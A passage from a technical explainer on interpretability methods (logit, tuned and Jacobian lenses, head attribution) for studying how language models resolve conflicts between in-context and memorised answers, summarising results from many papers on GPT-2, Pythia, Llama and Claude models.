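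This is the broadest evidence on timing, and it covers models far larger and newer than GPT-2, but the way the gap was measured has two weaknesses. The first is that averaging can hide gaps of opposite sign. If half the prompts have a gap of +4 at some layer and the other half have a gap of −4, the average is zero, even though the lens clearly separates the answers in every prompt. This matters little for GPT-2 small in Ortu and colleagues' study, since the model nearly always gave the answer from the context, but many of the 31 models gave a mixture of answers. Sorting the runs by outcome before averaging avoids the problem. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, for example, when the prompt prohibited a word, the word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell in the runs where the model avoided the word, but kept rising in the runs where the model used it.

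The other weakness is that the lens compares only the first token of each city's name, at the position right after "A:", so it can't distinguish names that share a first token. A model may also start its answer with other words, such as "The capital of Poland is". The gap then compares two tokens that the model is not about to write.

Earlier layers may contain information about the conflict even when the gap appears late. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, compared the lens with linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a particular piece of information in a model's vectors. They gave four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models worked examples that followed a hidden rule, such as addition, except for one that followed a different rule, such as multiplication. This conflict is within the prompt, because the models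 could only guess without examples.

A single bad example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. When it turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer usually followed the bad example's rule (81% of the time in Qwen3-4B). The probes detected both rules in the early and middle layers, while the lens gave both almost no probability until the late layers. In the topmost layer that Jiao and colleagues show, the bad example lowered the correct rule's probability from 0.53 to 0.39, and the wrong rule had a probability of 0.22.

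Part of this difference may come from the methods. For the lens, Jiao and colleagues changed the prompts to ask for the rule itself instead of the result, and they plotted probabilities, which conceal small differences in early layers. But the difference could also arise if a model first stores information about the rules in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode, and turns it into a prediction later. In that case, the conflict becomes visible in the second half of the network as a choice between two output tokens, but the information behind that choice may be present much earlier.

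### Halawi and colleagues on false demonstrations

The logit lens can also show whether an intermediate layer favours a better answer than the model's final one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found that this happened when a prompt contained many examples with false labels. They studied 11 models on 14 text-classification datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled examples followed by a new item to classify.

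The misleading prompts mislabeled every example consistently, with all positive reviews labeled "negative" and all negative reviews labeled "positive". With 40 examples, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by 28 percentage points compared with correct labels, while random labels lowered it by 15 points. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples suggested, so it was following their pattern and not just making more mistakes.

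Halawi and colleagues then decoded the answer after each layer. At first, accuracy rose similarly with correct and false examples. At what they call the critical layers, around layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but began to fall with false ones, a decline they named overthinking. The table gives average accuracy for the full model and for the same model with its late layers removed, which is equivalent to reading the lens at the last remaining layer.

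| Model | Layers kept | False labels, full model | False labels, late layers removed | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 30 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 16 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's improvement, of the three, is clearly larger than the noise. Llama 2 7B, which is not in the table, offers further support because its reading at layer 19 was more accurate than its final output on all 14 datasets.

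Even in GPT-J, false examples lowered the accuracy of intermediate predictions. At layer 16, accuracy was 64.0% with correct labels and 47.7% with false ones, a difference of 16 points. More than half of the final accuracy gap had appeared by then, and the later layers added the rest. This fits better with false labels gaining influence over several layers than with the model holding the right answer intact and discarding it at the end. Halawi and colleagues began from the conjecture that the model "knows" the right answer and says the wrong one, but the logit lens alone can't establish that.

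Halawi and colleagues also tested which parts of the late layers lowered accuracy. Removing only the late attention heads from GPT-J raised accuracy with false labels to 47.6%, nearly as much as removing whole layers, while removing only the late MLP blocks left it at 38.0%. They then looked for heads that attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item. Removing the five strongest such heads, about 1% of the total, narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by 38.9% on average. Removing five random heads had little effect. They call the five "false induction heads" because they copy false labels from similar examples.

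Halawi and colleagues' prompts differ from the iPhone prompt in ways that limit the comparison. They contain dozens of consistent errors instead of one, and they draw mostly on the model's general ability to classify text rather than on a single stored fact. The labels' ordinary meaning also matters. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one dataset of film reviews, the intermediate layers no longer did better than chance.

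### Late reversals in newer models

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found a sharper reversal with a different kind of misleading prompt. Eight examples all had the same label, such as "cat", and the model then had to label a description of a dog. Accuracy was at most 12% in each of six models, compared with 51 to 86% when the examples included both labels. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, lens accuracy was close to 100% in layers 9 to 11 and fell to 0% by layer 14.

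Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it. The comparison with balanced examples makes this less certain, because accuracy there was also close to 100% in the middle layers and fell to 49%, about chance, in the upper ones. Moreover, accuracy measured how often "dog" scored higher than "cat" on descriptions of dogs, so a lens that favoured "dog" in the middle layers regardless of the description would also have reached 100%. Liu argues that comparing the two conditions cancels any such bias. That is true of the difference between them, but the claim that the middle layers had found the right answer depends on the 100% itself. Halawi and colleagues had guarded against this problem by adjusting their accuracy scores for each model's general preference among the labels.

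Another of Liu's experiments suggests that copying a single label, as the false induction heads do, is only part of the explanation. When the examples used varied nonsense labels ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"), there was no single label to copy. Four models still gave these five words 42 to 67% of the probability, and "dog" less than 0.2%.

*When Context Misleads* (2026) also points to the late layers. In Qwen3-4B Base, it identified individual MLP neurons that became more active when misleading examples were present and that directly favoured the answer the examples suggested. Most were in layers 33 to 35, the end of the network. The search covered only MLP neurons from layer 24 upwards, so the result doesn't contradict the emphasis that Halawi and colleagues placed on attention. The larger Qwen3 models in the study were misled more often, although they did better on ordinary tasks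 with examples.

A late change can also go against the context. *CoRect* (2026) describes questions, such as how many episodes a season of a television series had, for which the right answer was highly probable in intermediate layers and then lost. The paper attributes this to interference from stored knowledge and calls it parametric suppression. In 154 cases the right answer disappeared in the later stages of the network, and in 128 it led until the last layer. These counts don't show that intermediate layers are a better source of answers, because a user who doesn't already know the right answer can't search the layers for one that favours it and has to choose a layer in advance.

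Early exiting stops a model at an intermediate layer and uses that layer's prediction. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) tested early exiting as a way to stop models before false examples took effect, but found that early layers were often confident in wrong answers. It therefore allowed exits only from layer 16 onwards in its 32-layer models, a cutoff chosen by trial. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama 2 and other models of its generation behave quite differently from the latest models under early exiting. Halawi and colleagues tested only models from that generation or earlier, so the critical layers and gains from stopping early that they found may not carry over to current models.

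## Checking whether the lens can be trusted

The logit lens gave much stranger readings for Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, than for GPT-2 small. When Dotsinski and colleagues decoded both answers after each layer, they found almost nothing for either in the first 15 layers. Both logits rose slowly until about layer 20, after which the curves resembled those of Pythia-6.9B. The last layer alone added about half of each answer's final logit.

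Taken literally, these readings mean that the first half of the network holds no trace of Google or Apple, and that the last layer contributes as much as the other 31 together. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that the lens may work badly on larger models. But Pythia-6.9B is almost as large, and its early layers gave weak readings rather than empty ones, a difference they call unexpected. Llama may also distribute the computation across its early layers in a way that their methods don't detect. They found the jump in the last layer even harder to explain, and thought it might come from a process specific to the model.

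A simpler explanation could also be that the code omits the final normalisation. The paper's formula leaves it out, multiplying the residual-stream vector directly by the unembedding. If the code does the same, every logit would scale with the length of the vector. Short vectors in early layers would then give logits near zero, and a last layer that lengthened the vector would raise the logits of both answers at once. However, the formula may only be shorthand.

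Whatever caused the jump, it is poor evidence that Llama chooses between the answers in its last layer. If both logits are at half their final values just before that layer, the gap between them is also half its final value, so the same answer is already ahead.

### How a reading goes wrong

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. In a toy model whose vectors have only two numbers, the unembedding might score Google by the first number and Apple by the second. If layer 10 stored information about Google in the second number and a later layer moved it to the first, the lens would decode the layer 10 vector (0, 3) as Apple, even though the model would go on to predict Google. With thousands of numbers per vector, such a mismatch is more likely to produce an unrelated token or no clear reading.

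Real models change their coordinates between layers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) measured how the numbers in Pythia 12B's vectors vary together at each layer. These patterns differed more between layers that were further apart, and the last layer's pattern often differed sharply from those of the layers before it.

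The effect on the lens can be severe. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. On the iPhone prompt, a lens with this fault would return "by" at the final "by", which is easy to recognise as an error. It would also return "Google" at the word "Google", which would be as uninformative as it was in the first layers of GPT-2 small.

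The lens can also favour some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, so the lens gave tokens roughly 16 to 32 times too little probability on average, weighting each token by how often the model predicts it. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits.

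In a conflict experiment, a lens with a fixed bias toward Google over Apple would add a constant to the logit gap between them. A reader could mistake this constant for a sign that Google, the context answer, leads in the early layers.

Answers of several tokens cause a different problem, because the lens scores one token at a time. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used a corrected version of the lens to follow correctly recalled facts through Pythia-6.9B in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. One-token answers first ranked top at about layer 15 on average. For three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token first ranked top at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. If the memorised answer is one token long and the context answer is three, the memorised answer may therefore appear at an earlier layer because of its length rather than the conflict.

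Finally, a layer may hold information that isn't yet in the form of an output word, as Jiao and colleagues' probes suggested. So when the lens shows nothing, as in the first 15 layers of Llama, that doesn't prove the fact is absent.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tried to correct these faults by adding a learned step in front of the normalisation and unembedding:

logits_l = W_U · norm(A_l · x_l + b_l)

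The matrix A_l translates the coordinates of layer l into those of the last layer. In the toy model, it would swap the two numbers. The vector b_l is a constant that represents what the later layers add on average, whereas the logit lens treats that contribution as zero. Together, the matrix and the constant form an affine map, and each layer has its own.

Training adjusts A_l and b_l to bring the lens's probabilities close to the model's final ones, and leaves the model's weights alone. The quantity it minimises is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over many positions in ordinary text:

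D(P‖Q_l) = Σ_t P(t) · log(P(t) / Q_l(t))

P(t) is the model's final probability for token t, and Q_l(t) is the lens's probability for it at layer l. The lens is trained to match the model's own output, even when that output is wrong, rather than the actual next token in the text, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model lacks. Training took 250 steps and about 65 million tokens, which the team's code can process in under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

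On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias and much lower perplexity than the logit lens. Perplexity measures how uncertain predictions are about the actual text. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues used it to repeat Halawi and colleagues' experiment on three of these models, and again found that accuracy with false examples peaked in an earlier layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

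A trained lens might predict well by using information in the vector that the model never uses, so good predictions aren't enough to make it trustworthy. Belrose and colleagues therefore searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens's output. They erased each direction from the model's vectors, by setting it to its average value, and measured how much the model's output changed. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

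In a second test, on Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the most important directions with values from other texts and compared how the lens's predictions and the model's output changed. The two tended to shift in similar ways, especially in later layers, and the match was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Both tests used small models and ordinary text, so they support the method in general more than any particular reading of a conflict prompt.

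### What the tuned lens adds to the Llama case

Gupta and colleagues also applied the tuned lens to Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the model that Dotsinski and colleagues studied. One-token facts first ranked top at about layer 20 on average, compared with layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B. Part of the difference between the two model families remains after the tuned lens corrects for each layer's coordinates, so the slow start in Llama seems to be more than a fault of the logit lens. The result also fits the argument that the last layer mostly strengthens an answer that is already ahead. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the prompts contained no conflict and the two Llama models are not identical.

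Gupta and colleagues also used the tuned lens to estimate the layer at which a model has gathered the valid options for a question, such as A, B, C and D. They then checked the estimate without a lens by copying a vector from a question about sentiment into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but at a later layer it answered "positive" or "negative". The lens predicted the layer of this switch well in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but not in Llama 3 8B, partly because "neutral", which wasn't one of the options, ranked near the top.

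Early layers remain hard to interpret even with the correction. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the tuned lens's top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model starts with statistical guesses and refines them later. To check the lens, they showed that its average probability for each token matches that of the final output. But a lens that returned general word frequencies for every text would also pass this check. They also retrained the lens with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still very often the top prediction. This makes it less likely that training gave too much weight to common words, but it doesn't show that the early predictions depend on the text.

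In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic applied several lenses to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens differed from the logit lens almost entirely because of the constant b_l, and without it the two gave nearly the same readings. Since b_l is the same for every prompt, this suggests that the tuned lens's better early predictions in this model came from ignoring the input.

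### When the lens predicts too well

Training a lens to match the model's output can also hide intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues tested prompts that require the model to work out an unstated intermediate step. In one, the model had to arrive at Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers. The lens had apparently learned to infer the likely answer from early signals, and this answer displaced the intermediate step.

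The same could happen to a memorised answer that loses to the context. If a model nearly always repeats the company named in the prompt, the tuned lens best matches its output by ranking Google first as early as possible. Apple might still be present in the vector, but the training objective does little to make the lens show it. The layer where Google overtakes Apple under the tuned lens may therefore not be the layer where the model raises Google's score. But when even this lens shows an answer late, as in Llama 3 8B, that is somewhat stronger evidence that the answer wasn't readable earlier.

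### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens to read intermediate steps without training a predictor of the output. Suppose one makes a small change to the vector at one position in layer l. The final vectors at that position and at later positions will change in response. A Jacobian is a matrix that records these responses: each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the intermediate vector. The lens uses the average of many such matrices:

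J_l = E[∂x_(L,t′) / ∂x_(l,t)], with t′ ≥ t

logits_l = W_U · norm(J_l · x_l)

In these formulas, t is the position of the change, t′ is the position of the response, and L is the last layer. E averages over both positions and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. If J_l were the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the result would be the logit lens.

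The lens averages Jacobians over many texts, so a direction that makes the model more likely to write "Google" in many of them will survive, while effects that occur in only one text will mostly cancel out. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) derives this formally, showing that the lens favours directions that grow strongly through the layers and act consistently across contexts and across distances between tokens. The average may also depend on relatively few cases. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the size of the Jacobians, and proposes dropping the rest as noise.

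A reading is a ranked list of words that the vector tends, on average, to make the model produce now or later. In Sonnet 4.5, the list is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In the middle layers it often contains concepts related to the task, and in the last few it switches to the next token. When the researchers told the model to think about citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in several middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the sentence nor the output. A high score for Apple in the middle of the iPhone prompt would therefore mean that Apple is available for the model to say, but not that the model would say it next.

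The table summarises how the lenses compared in Gurnee and colleagues' tests on Claude models.

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step before normalisation | None | Learned affine map | Averaged Jacobian |
| Predicting the next token | Between the other two at most layers | Best | Worst at most layers |
| Finding known intermediate steps | Second | Worst | Best |

For the last row, the team wrote six sets of prompts in which the intermediate word was known in advance and appeared in neither the prompt nor the expected output. The Jacobian lens did best on all six, though only modestly better than the logit lens on two. Its directions also had larger effects on the model. On the multi-step questions, removing its direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction for the same word.

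*J-Space* (2026), an article published on Hugging Face, shows the difference between the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on an open model, the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" after layer 26. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24. One prompt can't show how often this happens, but the result is consistent with the larger comparison on Claude.

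The Jacobian lens also has limits. It still works with single tokens, so "photosynthesis" shows up as "phot". It also returns an unstructured list, which is a serious limitation for studying knowledge conflicts. A reading that contained "iPhone", "Google" and "Apple" wouldn't show which company the prompt had linked to the phone and which came from the weights. Some readings make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know why. They also can't tell whether early layers lack content that the model could put into words or hold it in a form that the lens can't read.

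They also found that the lens missed some information the model used. When Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage in the past tense, "past" did not appear in the lens readings at the passage. It did appear when they asked the model which period the passage described. So, as with the logit lens, a blank reading doesn't prove that the information is absent.

### Tests on other models

Claude's weights are private, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the same models, but they can fit the lens to open ones. The results so far are mixed. Anthropic published invited commentaries on its paper from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Anthropic reports that Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some findings on an open model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that the method has found something significant,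 but warns against relying too much on explanations that researchers devise after seeing the results. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, reports that the lens gave better readings than the logit lens on all six of its test sets, using a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. The chapter did not test whether the lens's directions affect the model.

*J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the opposite. The Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. It often ranked the answer in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1st and 43rd. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

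Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst at predicting the next token, so the first of these failures conflicts with their results less than it seems to. The poor result on later tokens is harder to dismiss, because the lens is defined to include effects on later positions. But it averages those effects over all later positions, which is different from predicting the word three places ahead. GPT-2 may also be too small, since the Anthropic team doesn't know how well its findings hold for small models.

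A mistake in the code can also be hard to notice. The notes to *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describe a mistake where the program reads the vector entering a layer instead of the one leaving it. The resulting matrix belongs to the neighbouring layer, but its cosine similarity to the correct matrix is 0.96 (1 is a perfect match), so the error looks like noise.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested nine open models that process both images and text. The token that each model finally produced was rarely readable in early layers and became readable mainly in a middle band. This supports the general pattern only weakly. The researchers used these same readings, along with other measures, to decide where the band began and ended, so some agreement was guaranteed.

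Researchers could now check the Llama readings with a Jacobian lens. *jspace-lenses* provides one for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fitted on 1,000 prompts, and Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* lets users view readings from several open models in a browser. The two sets of Llama readings wouldn't be directly comparable, because Dotsinski and colleagues used the base model. This kind of difference mattered little, at least for the tuned lens, when Belrose and colleagues moved a lens from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, an assistant built from that model.

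### Checks for a conflict experiment

A first check is to read the same prompts with more than one lens. If the logit gap opens at about the same layer under the logit lens and the tuned lens, a mismatch of coordinates is less likely to explain it. If Google leads early only under the tuned lens, that lens may be predicting the model's later output. The Jacobian lens can help find a memorised answer that the tuned lens ranks below other tokens, but its gap doesn't predict the next token and shouldn't be put on the same scale as the gaps from the other two lenses.

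Control tokens show whether a change is specific to the two answers. In the iPhone prompt, one could also track Samsung and Nokia, two companies that are in neither answer, and an unrelated word such as "river". If the last layer of Llama raised all five logits by a similar factor, the jump would be weak evidence about the conflict. If it raised the four companies but not "river", the effect might apply to company names in general.

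Unrelated prompts reveal a lens's standing preferences. An experimenter can record the gap between Google and Apple on text about cooking or rivers, where neither company is a sensible continuation. Exchanging the roles of the two answers is a stricter test. In "Redefine: Gmail was developed by Apple. Gmail was developed by", Apple is the context answer and Google the memorised one. If the lens adds a constant c in favour of Google, and g₁ and g₂ are the gaps that an unbiased lens would show on the two prompts, then

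gap on the iPhone prompt = g₁ + c

gap on the Gmail prompt = g₂ − c

The average of the two is (g₁ + g₂)/2, so the constant drops out. A bias that varies with the prompt would remain.

None of these checks shows that the model uses what the lens displays. Testing that requires an intervention, such as exchanging the lens's directions for two words inside the model and seeing whether the output changes to match. In *J-Space*, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged concepts such as France and China in this way. The answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. A random change of the same size is a useful control, since any large enough disturbance can alter an answer.

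The other option needs no lens, so it is well suited to checking a blank reading. One could run Llama on the iPhone prompt with Samsung as the false company, store the vector at the final "by" after layer 15, and copy it into the same place in the Google prompt. If the model then answers Samsung, the vector already carried the context answer and the lens failed to show it. If the model still answers Google, the result is less clear, because the vector may not have carried the context answer, or later layers may have copied "Google" from the prompt and overwritten it.

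## Tracing the outcome to attention blocks and heads

The logit lens shows the layer at which the logit for "Google" overtakes the logit for "Apple", but not which attention head or MLP block is responsible. Head attribution divides the final gap between the two logits among the attention heads and MLP blocks.

The method works because the residual stream is a running sum. An attention block's output is itself the sum of its heads' outputs, so the last vector at the final "by" of the iPhone prompt is the starting vector plus the outputs of all heads and MLP blocks. The unembedding contains one vector of weights, w, for each token. To find a head's share of the gap, one projects only that head's output h onto the difference between the vectors for the two answers:

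share of h = (w_Google − w_Apple) · h / s

Here s is the number by which the final normalisation divides the vector. (The normalisation also subtracts an average and rescales each number, but the w vectors can include those steps.) The same formula works for an MLP block or a whole attention block. Together with the contributions from the starting vector and the constants that the model adds for every prompt, the shares add up to the final gap.

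The sum is correct only if s keeps its value from the original run. Removing a head's output would also change s, so the head's share is not exactly the amount by which the gap would change without the head. If s fell from 10 to 9, for example, every other share would grow by about 11%.

Attribution also counts only direct effects. The previous-token head that helps to copy "Google" writes at the position of "Google", not at the final "by", so it gets no share of the gap for that help, even though the induction head might fail without it. For the same reason, attribution leaves out the associations that MLP blocks add to "iPhone". A small share is therefore weak evidence that a part doesn't matter.

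### Dividing the invented gap

In the invented example, the final gap was 3.0. Suppose attribution divided it like this:

| Part of the model | Share of the logit gap |
|---|---|
| Copying heads | +4.0 |
| MLP blocks | +0.8 |
| One suppressing head | −1.2 |
| Everything else | −0.6 |
| Total | +3.0 |

The copying heads alone contribute more than the whole gap, and the suppressing head offsets part of that contribution. Without the suppressing head, and with everything else unchanged, the gap would be 4.2 and the odds of Google against Apple would be 67 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. In a real model, removing a head often changes what other parts do, because later heads can compensate for the missing one.

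The suppressing head's share of −1.2 could come from raising Apple's logit by 1.2 or from lowering Google's by 1.2, and the shares don't show which. Only the first requires information about who really makes the iPhone. Telling them apart requires measuring the head's effect on each logit separately and comparing it with the effects of other heads, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities.

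A group's total can also hide positive and negative contributions that partly cancel. The −0.6 for everything else might be the sum of +2.0 and −2.6, in which case the suppressing head would supply about a third of the negative contributions. If all the other parts were negative, the head would supply two thirds.

### The heads in GPT-2 small

Ortu and colleagues applied this method to GPT-2 small and found that attention blocks moved the gap more than MLP blocks in almost every layer. Neither type of block moved it much in layers 0 to 4. (These papers number layers and heads from zero, so the last of the 12 layers is layer 11.) Dotsinski and colleagues replicated the study on prompts they had filtered again. They found that attention blocks peaked at about +1.3 in layers 7 and 9, while no MLP block exceeded about +0.7. In the original study, the last attention block moved the gap in the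 opposite direction, with a share of about −0.8.

A few heads account for most of this. L9H6 (head 6 of layer 9), L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 all strongly favour the context answer. L9H6 and L9H9 together supply 65% of layer 9's contribution, and L7H2 and L7H10 supply 75% of the positive contribution in layer 7. Only two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, contribute strongly in the other direction, supplying 33% and 37% of all the negative contributions in the network.

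At the final "by", all the heads with large shares, whether they favour Apple or Google, attend mainly to "Google". Even the heads that favour Apple attend more to "Google" than to "iPhone", where the early layers recall the stored fact. Because the attention patterns look alike, an experimenter couldn't tell from them alone which answer a head favours. The heads differ in the matrices that determine what they write after reading.

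Ortu and colleagues then looked at the two logits separately. L10H7 lowers the logit of the context answer by 1.13 and L11H10 lowers it by 1.05, the largest reductions from any heads in the model. Their contributions to the memorised answer are below the average for their layers. So these heads favour Apple by lowering Google's logit, and there is no sign that they raise Apple's.

Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed this. One passage of their paper says the two heads favour the context answer, but their measurements show the opposite. They also found that the most important heads differ slightly between topics. More than half of the original prompts concern cars and electronics, so the list above describes those topics best.

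### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues had already studied L10H7 in *Copy Suppression* (2023), using ordinary text instead of conflict prompts. They found that the head's main job is to lower the score of a token that earlier layers already predict and that also appears earlier in the text. In the iPhone prompt, it would work as follows:

1. Induction heads in earlier layers raise the logit of "Google" at the final "by".
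2. L10H7 attends to the earlier position of "Google", because its query there matches the word the model is about to predict.
3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "Google".

An induction head does almost the reverse, attending to the same word but writing a vector with the opposite effect on it. McDougall and colleagues argue that suppression improves the model's calibration, because simple copying would otherwise make it too confident. Ortu and colleagues suggest instead that lowering the copied answer may be easier for a model to learn than raising the stored one.

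The behavioural evidence is consistent with this, since the share of memorised answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65% when Ortu and colleagues removed both suppressing heads. Most of the few memorised answers that GPT-2 small gave therefore depended on heads that apparently contribute no information about the memorised answer. Apple's score still has to come from other parts of the model, but Apple becomes the top prediction only if something lowers Google's score.

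This mechanism doesn't depend on whether the copied word is true. If the prompt had correctly named Apple, and earlier heads had copied it, copy suppression should lower Apple's logit in the same way. Because the context is always false in conflict prompts, a reader who saw only the shares from those prompts could easily mistake L10H7 for a head that detects false statements.

### Pythia and Llama

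In Pythia-6.9B, Ortu and colleagues found the same general pattern, and the main heads favouring the memorised answer were L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8. These heads also attend to the context answer. The attention blocks again contribute more than the MLP blocks, but in the replication their shares were smaller than in GPT-2 small and spread over more layers. Dotsinski and colleagues also found more specialised heads, which isn't surprising in a model with 1,024 heads instead of 144.

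Specialisation is much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. Blocks of both kinds contribute very little until about layer 23. After that, L27H20 clearly favours the context answer, but no other head contributes much to it. Several heads support the memorised answer, with L28H15 and L31H14 contributing most. Disabling L27H20, or strengthening the other two, had only a mild effect on the answers.

Dotsinski and colleagues can't tell whether the computation is spread more widely across the model or their method misses part of it, and the same is true of Llama's almost empty early lens readings. Attribution would miss heads that affect the output mainly through later layers, even if those heads were highly specialised.

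### Memory heads and in-context heads

A few months before Ortu and colleagues, Yu and colleagues used head attribution on conflict prompts in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. For each of three models, they took 100 prompts about capitals on which the model gave the false city and 100 on which it gave the true one. They classed heads that consistently pushed towards the true city as candidate memory heads, and heads that consistently pushed towards the false one as candidate in-context heads. Consistency matters because the heads' shares varied between batches of prompts. From each group, the researchers kept the one head that changed the most answers when they scaled its output.

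| Model | Favours the context answer | Favours the memorised answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | L7H2, L7H10, L9H6, L9H9, L10H0, L10H10 | L10H7, L11H10 | Ortu and colleagues |
| Pythia-6.9B | Not named individually | L17H28, L20H18, L21H8 | Ortu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | L27H20 | L28H15, L31H14 | Dotsinski and colleagues |
| GPT-2 XL | L25H20 | L35H19 | Yu and colleagues |
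| Pythia-1.4B | L19H14 | L15H7 | Yu and colleagues |
| Pythia-2.8B | L17H31 | L17H17 | Yu and colleagues |

(For Pythia-1.4B, the paper gives the in-context head three different numbers in different places: 14, 12 and 4, all in layer 19. The first is the one in the main results.)

Yu and colleagues also examined what the memory head of Pythia-1.4B, L15H7, can write. They multiplied the two matrices that turn what a head reads into what it writes, used singular value decomposition to split the product into directions ordered by strength, and decoded each direction with the unembedding. Many of the top tokens for L15H7 were geographical, while those for the context head were not. They conclude that the memory head promotes geographical information rather than something more abstract, such as truthfulness.

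This differs from copy suppression, because a head that writes geographical words seems to add support for the true capital. But it would probably raise London's score as well as Warsaw's, and its share of the gap reflects only the difference between the two scores. The evidence also comes from only one head. An alternative memory head in the same model affected the answers similarly but gave no such clear list of words.

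The heads' geographical specialisation may explain why their effect didn't carry over to other facts. On CounterFact prompts about products and other subjects, scaling the same heads lowered the shares of both memorised and context answers, and the model gave more answers that were neither. "Memory head" therefore describes L15H7's role in questions about capitals but is too broad as a general name.

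Even within one model, a head can contribute to both processes. L10H0 in GPT-2 small is one of the heads that most strongly promote the context answer on the iPhone prompts, and according to *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* it also helps the model recall capitals. The head may simply move whatever word the prompt makes relevant, which would explain both findings.

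### Heads that change roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their roles when the form of the conflict changes. They gave Gemma, a small model from Google, questions about capitals with misleading context that was either a single false sentence or a coherent paragraph supporting the false capital with made-up evidence.

The researchers zeroed the output of one head at a time, rather than using attribution, and measured how the probability of each answer changed. This change includes the head's indirect effects. The table shows the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the context answer in the single-sentence condition.

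| Head removed | Context answer, one sentence | Memorised answer, one sentence | Context answer, paragraph | Memorised answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

For two of the four, the effect reversed. With one false sentence, removing L9H3 helped the context answer, so the head had been working against it. With a paragraph, removing the same head hurt the context answer, so the head had been supporting it. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the context answer would be a memory head in the usual terminology. The reversal is the same whatever one calls them.)

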